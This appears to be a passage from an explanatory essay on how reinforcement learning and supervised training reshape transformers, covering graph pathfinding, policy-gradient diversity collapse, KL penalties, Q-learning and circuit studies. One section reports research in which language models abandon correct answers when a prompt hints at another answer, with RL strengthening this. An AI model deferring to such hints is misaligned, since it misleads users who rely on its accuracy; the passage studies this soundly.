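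Suppose the data consist of two paths, 1–2–3 and 3–4–5. Together they contain every edge of the route 1–2–3–4–5. But the first path has node 3 as its target, and the second never visits node 1, so the data don't determine which move to make from node 1 when the target is node 5.

A real network still has to predict something, and it uses the same weights for many predictions. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, analysed a simplified transformer that scores each candidate node as

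score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(target, k).

In the example, training raises M(1, 2), because the data contain that move. It also raises V(5, 4) and V(5, 5), because nodes 4 and 5 come next on the way to node 5, and it keeps lowering V(5, 2), because node 2 never does. At node 1, the legal move to node 2 then has a high M term and a low V term, while the illegal jumps to nodes 4 and 5 have a low M term and a high V term. In the paper's experiments, even ordinary transformers with six layers were usually much less accurate on pairs that could be connected only by joining pieces of several training paths.

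The failure came from these demonstrations' lack of coverage of combinations of target and current node. A lack of random moves can't explain it, because the demonstrations were themselves random walks. Supervised training can teach a network to join edges under other conditions, as Saparov and colleagues showed with balanced graphs, but their networks had the graph in the input and were trained on many problems that required joining edges.

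### Training on the model's own correct paths

Wang and colleagues then trained the same network with policy gradient, the basic method behind most RL for language models. The network samples a path, receives a reward R, and adjusts its parameters to lower

−R × (sum of log P(move) over the moves in the path).

If R is 1 for a valid path to the target and 0 for anything else, the failed paths drop out. What remains is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct paths. Each update is therefore the same as a supervised update on correct paths that the network has just written. (With a penalty for failure, failed paths would count too.)

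Any advantage over supervised training must then come from the new paths. In the main experiment, the network was trained only on start-target pairs from its original training set, but it could find new paths between them. Suppose 7 and 5 are such a pair, and an edge leads from 7 to 1. If the network happens to generate 7–1–2–3–4–5, it gets a reward, and its training data now include a move from node 1 towards node 5.

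Accuracy on unseen pairs rose during policy-gradient training but fell steadily when the researchers continued supervised training on the old paths. They attribute the difference to exploration, but their own theorem implies that the source of the correct paths doesn't matter. They could have tested whether the network has to explore for itself by training a second copy on the correct paths saved from the RL run, or on an equal number of fresh random walks. Without such a control, the result supports the coverage view just as well.

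The researchers used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, to look for changes in the learned edges. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements, which are the nodes of a graph, and an edge connects two arrangements if moving one block turns one into the other. The supervised data contained 50,000 paths, which together included every edge at least once. After supervised training, many rare edges had low values when the researchers extracted them from the network's weights. Policy gradient recovered more of these edges, and Q-learning, another RL method, recovered nearly all of them.

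This is evidence that the representation changed, but the researchers present it as heat maps without a numerical score, so the size of the change is hard to judge. A low weight also doesn't prove that the network had failed to learn an edge, because a network that reproduces frequencies should give rare moves a low probability.

The algorithm seems to have stayed the same. After supervised training and after both kinds of RL, the network attended mainly to the target and combined it with the current node. RL strengthened this pattern, and with Q-learning, attention on the target exceeded 95%. A one-layer network can implement few other procedures, so this experiment was unlikely to reveal a replacement.

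### Why the paths become less varied

Policy gradient also made the network's output less varied. The researchers sampled 100 paths for each start-target pair and counted the distinct correct ones. Without any restraint, training accuracy reached 100%, but the count kept falling until the network produced only one path per pair. Continued training then lowered accuracy on unseen pairs.

This happens even if all the correct paths earn the same reward. Suppose two moves are equally good and the network gives each a probability of 50%. It samples the first and gets a reward. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the split to 73:27, so the network is now more likely to sample the first move again. A later sample of the second move causes a larger correction, so the scores don't drift on average. But they keep fluctuating, and nothing pulls them back to an even split. Wang and colleagues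 prove that the expected distance from an even split, measured by KL divergence, never shrinks.

During RL, the training data that the network generates are at first as varied as its random-walk demonstrations, but they end up resembling expert routes with a fixed tie-breaking rule. By then, the network sees hardly any new combinations of target and current node.

A common remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the network from moving far from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength λ, training settles where every move that keeps some probability satisfies

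new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s/λ),

where s is the chance that a path containing the move succeeds. If two moves always succeed and the original model preferred one of them 9 to 1, the ratio stays 9 to 1. The penalty therefore preserves existing variety without creating more.

It also preserves mistakes. Suppose the original model gives a 10% probability to a move that always succeeds and 90% to one that always fails. Later training raises the successful move's probability to only 45% at λ = 0.5, but to more than 99.9% at λ = 0.1.

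The experiments showed the same trade-off. In a second set-up, RL added some pairs that were missing from the supervised stage and dropped some that had been in it. Without a penalty, the network learned the new pairs well but gradually forgot the old ones. A strong penalty prevented it from learning the new ones, and λ = 0.0001 gave the best balance.

### What Q-learning and step rewards add

In Q-learning, the network's score for a move estimates the reward that will follow. Training pulls the score towards

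reward for this step + highest score available at the next node.

Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for any move along an edge that doesn't exist. If the network keeps trying every move, they prove, its scores approach

score(k) = A(current node, k) + C(k, target) − 1,

where A is 1 if the edge exists and C is 1 if node k is the target or can reach it. A good move scores 1, a legal move to a dead end scores 0, and so does an illegal jump to a node that leads to the target. A move that is wrong in both ways scores −1.

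This can connect the two paths in the earlier example. With node 5 as the target, the move from 4 to 5 earns a score of 1. That value passes back to the move from 3 to 4, then to the moves from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2. The network has to try each of these moves while heading for node 5, but it doesn't have to make them all in one attempt, so it can learn from failed paths, which policy gradient with a 0–1 reward discards.

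All good moves get the same score, so the network still chooses a variety of them. But the scores are close together. If the network samples in proportion to e^score, a good move is only about 2.7 times as likely as an illegal jump with a score of 0, so the network needs a sharper sampling rule to navigate reliably.

In the main experiment, Q-learning with step rewards did considerably better than policy gradient on unseen pairs. When the only reward was for a valid complete path, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero. Under that reward, the value of moving to a node depends only on what can happen from there, so the scores can't reflect whether the current node has an edge to that node.

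The step reward provides information about which edges exist, which training with policy gradient did not provide, so the better map after Q-learning could come from that extra information. The analysis of the simplified transformer also suggests that Q-learning keeps the existing algorithm and completes its tables. M approaches the true list of edges and V approaches the true list of which nodes can reach which, up to constants that cancel, and the network still adds the two.

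### Which steps the training checks

Comparing supervised training with RL can hide differences in what each one checks. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* for functions such as parity, where the answer is the product of certain inputs, each +1 or −1. Their one-layer transformer writes intermediate products before the answer.

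If the inputs are −1, +1, −1, −1, the products of the first and second pairs are −1 and +1, so the answer is −1. Suppose the network wrongly writes +1 for the first pair. Under a step reward, which scores each step based on the one before it, the correct final step is then +1, because that follows from what the network wrote. A fixed label would still be −1, so training on it would penalise a correct multiplication.

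Lyu and colleagues prove that a network trained by RL with the step reward can learn all the steps in a single update. Supervised training on fixed labels, with the network's own earlier steps as input, teaches one step per update, because later labels are useful only once the earlier steps are right. If the input instead contains the correct earlier steps, which is called teacher forcing, the network learns all the steps at once. RL also teaches one step at a time if its rewards use the fixed labels. In every case the network ends up attending to the same relevant inputs, so the training method affects how it learns the algorithm but not which algorithm it learns.

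Parity is very hard to learn when the reward depends only on the final answer. There are 2^d possible parity functions of d inputs, and the variance of the gradient across them is at most proportional to 1/2^d, so with many inputs the gradient contains almost no information about which function is correct.

Good and poor procedures can also earn similar rewards when the reward is for the final answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, on their chain-following task, a transformer can earn almost the full reward even if it mostly steps backwards and wanders for a long time before reaching the end. Policy gradient still trains the model to step directly forwards if it is already slightly more likely to move forwards than backwards and enough of the training problems are easy.

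The researchers found that easy problems had a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles. It solved 52.9% of hard puzzles after RL on hard ones alone, and 96.2% after RL on a mixture of easy and hard ones. In a simpler version of the task, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the same written procedure, tracing the dependencies backwards and then calculating forwards. The researchers didn't compare these solutions with the original model's or examine the activations, so these results don't show that RL replaced an internal algorithm.

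Yang and colleagues designed a transformer with two attention heads and started it from zero, so they could follow how an algorithm forms in its weights. The model has to search a hidden tree, and an attempt ends if it repeats a move at the same node. One head learns to suppress branches the model has tried, and the other triggers a step back at a wrong leaf. After training on trees one level deep, the model still fails on deeper trees, because it doesn't reliably step back from an inner node after trying all its branches. Training on two-level trees strengthens the suppression until stepping back becomes the best remaining move, which completes the depth-first search algorithm. RL built this algorithm in a model that had no earlier method to replace, without any of the written search traces discussed in the previous section.

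### Retuned or replaced

Comparing language models before and after RL could provide stronger evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, examined why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In several models, a few attention heads accounted for much of the effect, and the pretrained versions already had these heads. The final RL stage usually made the hints more influential.

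To find out how RL changed the influence of a suggested answer, Gupta and colleagues took Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and, within each model, swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after RL. This moved the influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, in both directions. Some of the first random control swaps in Tulu had a similar effect, apparently because they included a layer with another important head. When the researchers excluded that layer too, all the new control swaps moved the influence by less than 30%. RL had mainly retuned an existing circuit. The same method could support the conclusion that RL had built a new circuit if a new behaviour depended on a component that did nothing comparable before RL.

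Counting shared components is less informative. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used for science questions, before and after further training with either RL or supervised learning. The circuit kept about 68% of its original heads after RL and 52% after supervised training. They take this as a sign that RL preserves existing mechanisms better. But each circuit included about half of the model's heads, so random circuits of the same sizes would share about 51% of the original heads in the RL case and 46% in the supervised case. The supervised figure is therefore only about 6 percentage points above chance. A shared head may also do different jobs in the two circuits.

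The Manhattan model trained on shortest paths would be good for testing this directly, because it has a partial map and usually fails after a single detour. Researchers could let it generate its own routes, force occasional detours and reward it for arriving. If it learned to recover from detours, they could repeat the teleportation edits to check whether its intersection vectors had become more reliable. Its map would have improved along with its accuracy only if more of the edits worked than before.

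To show that RL changed the algorithm, researchers would have to show that the model computes its moves differently afterwards. The large random-walk model keeps a running record of the taxi's position, and without that record it can no longer track the taxi. Researchers could delete the same record in the shortest-path model before and after RL, with routes and accuracy matched. If the deletion had little effect before RL but disabled the model afterwards, and if patching the stored positions then shifted the taxi's apparent location, the model would have switched to a new way of tracking the taxi. Training a copy of the model on the routes saved from the RL run would show whether the model had to generate those routes itself to make the switch. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show whether the switch was reliable.
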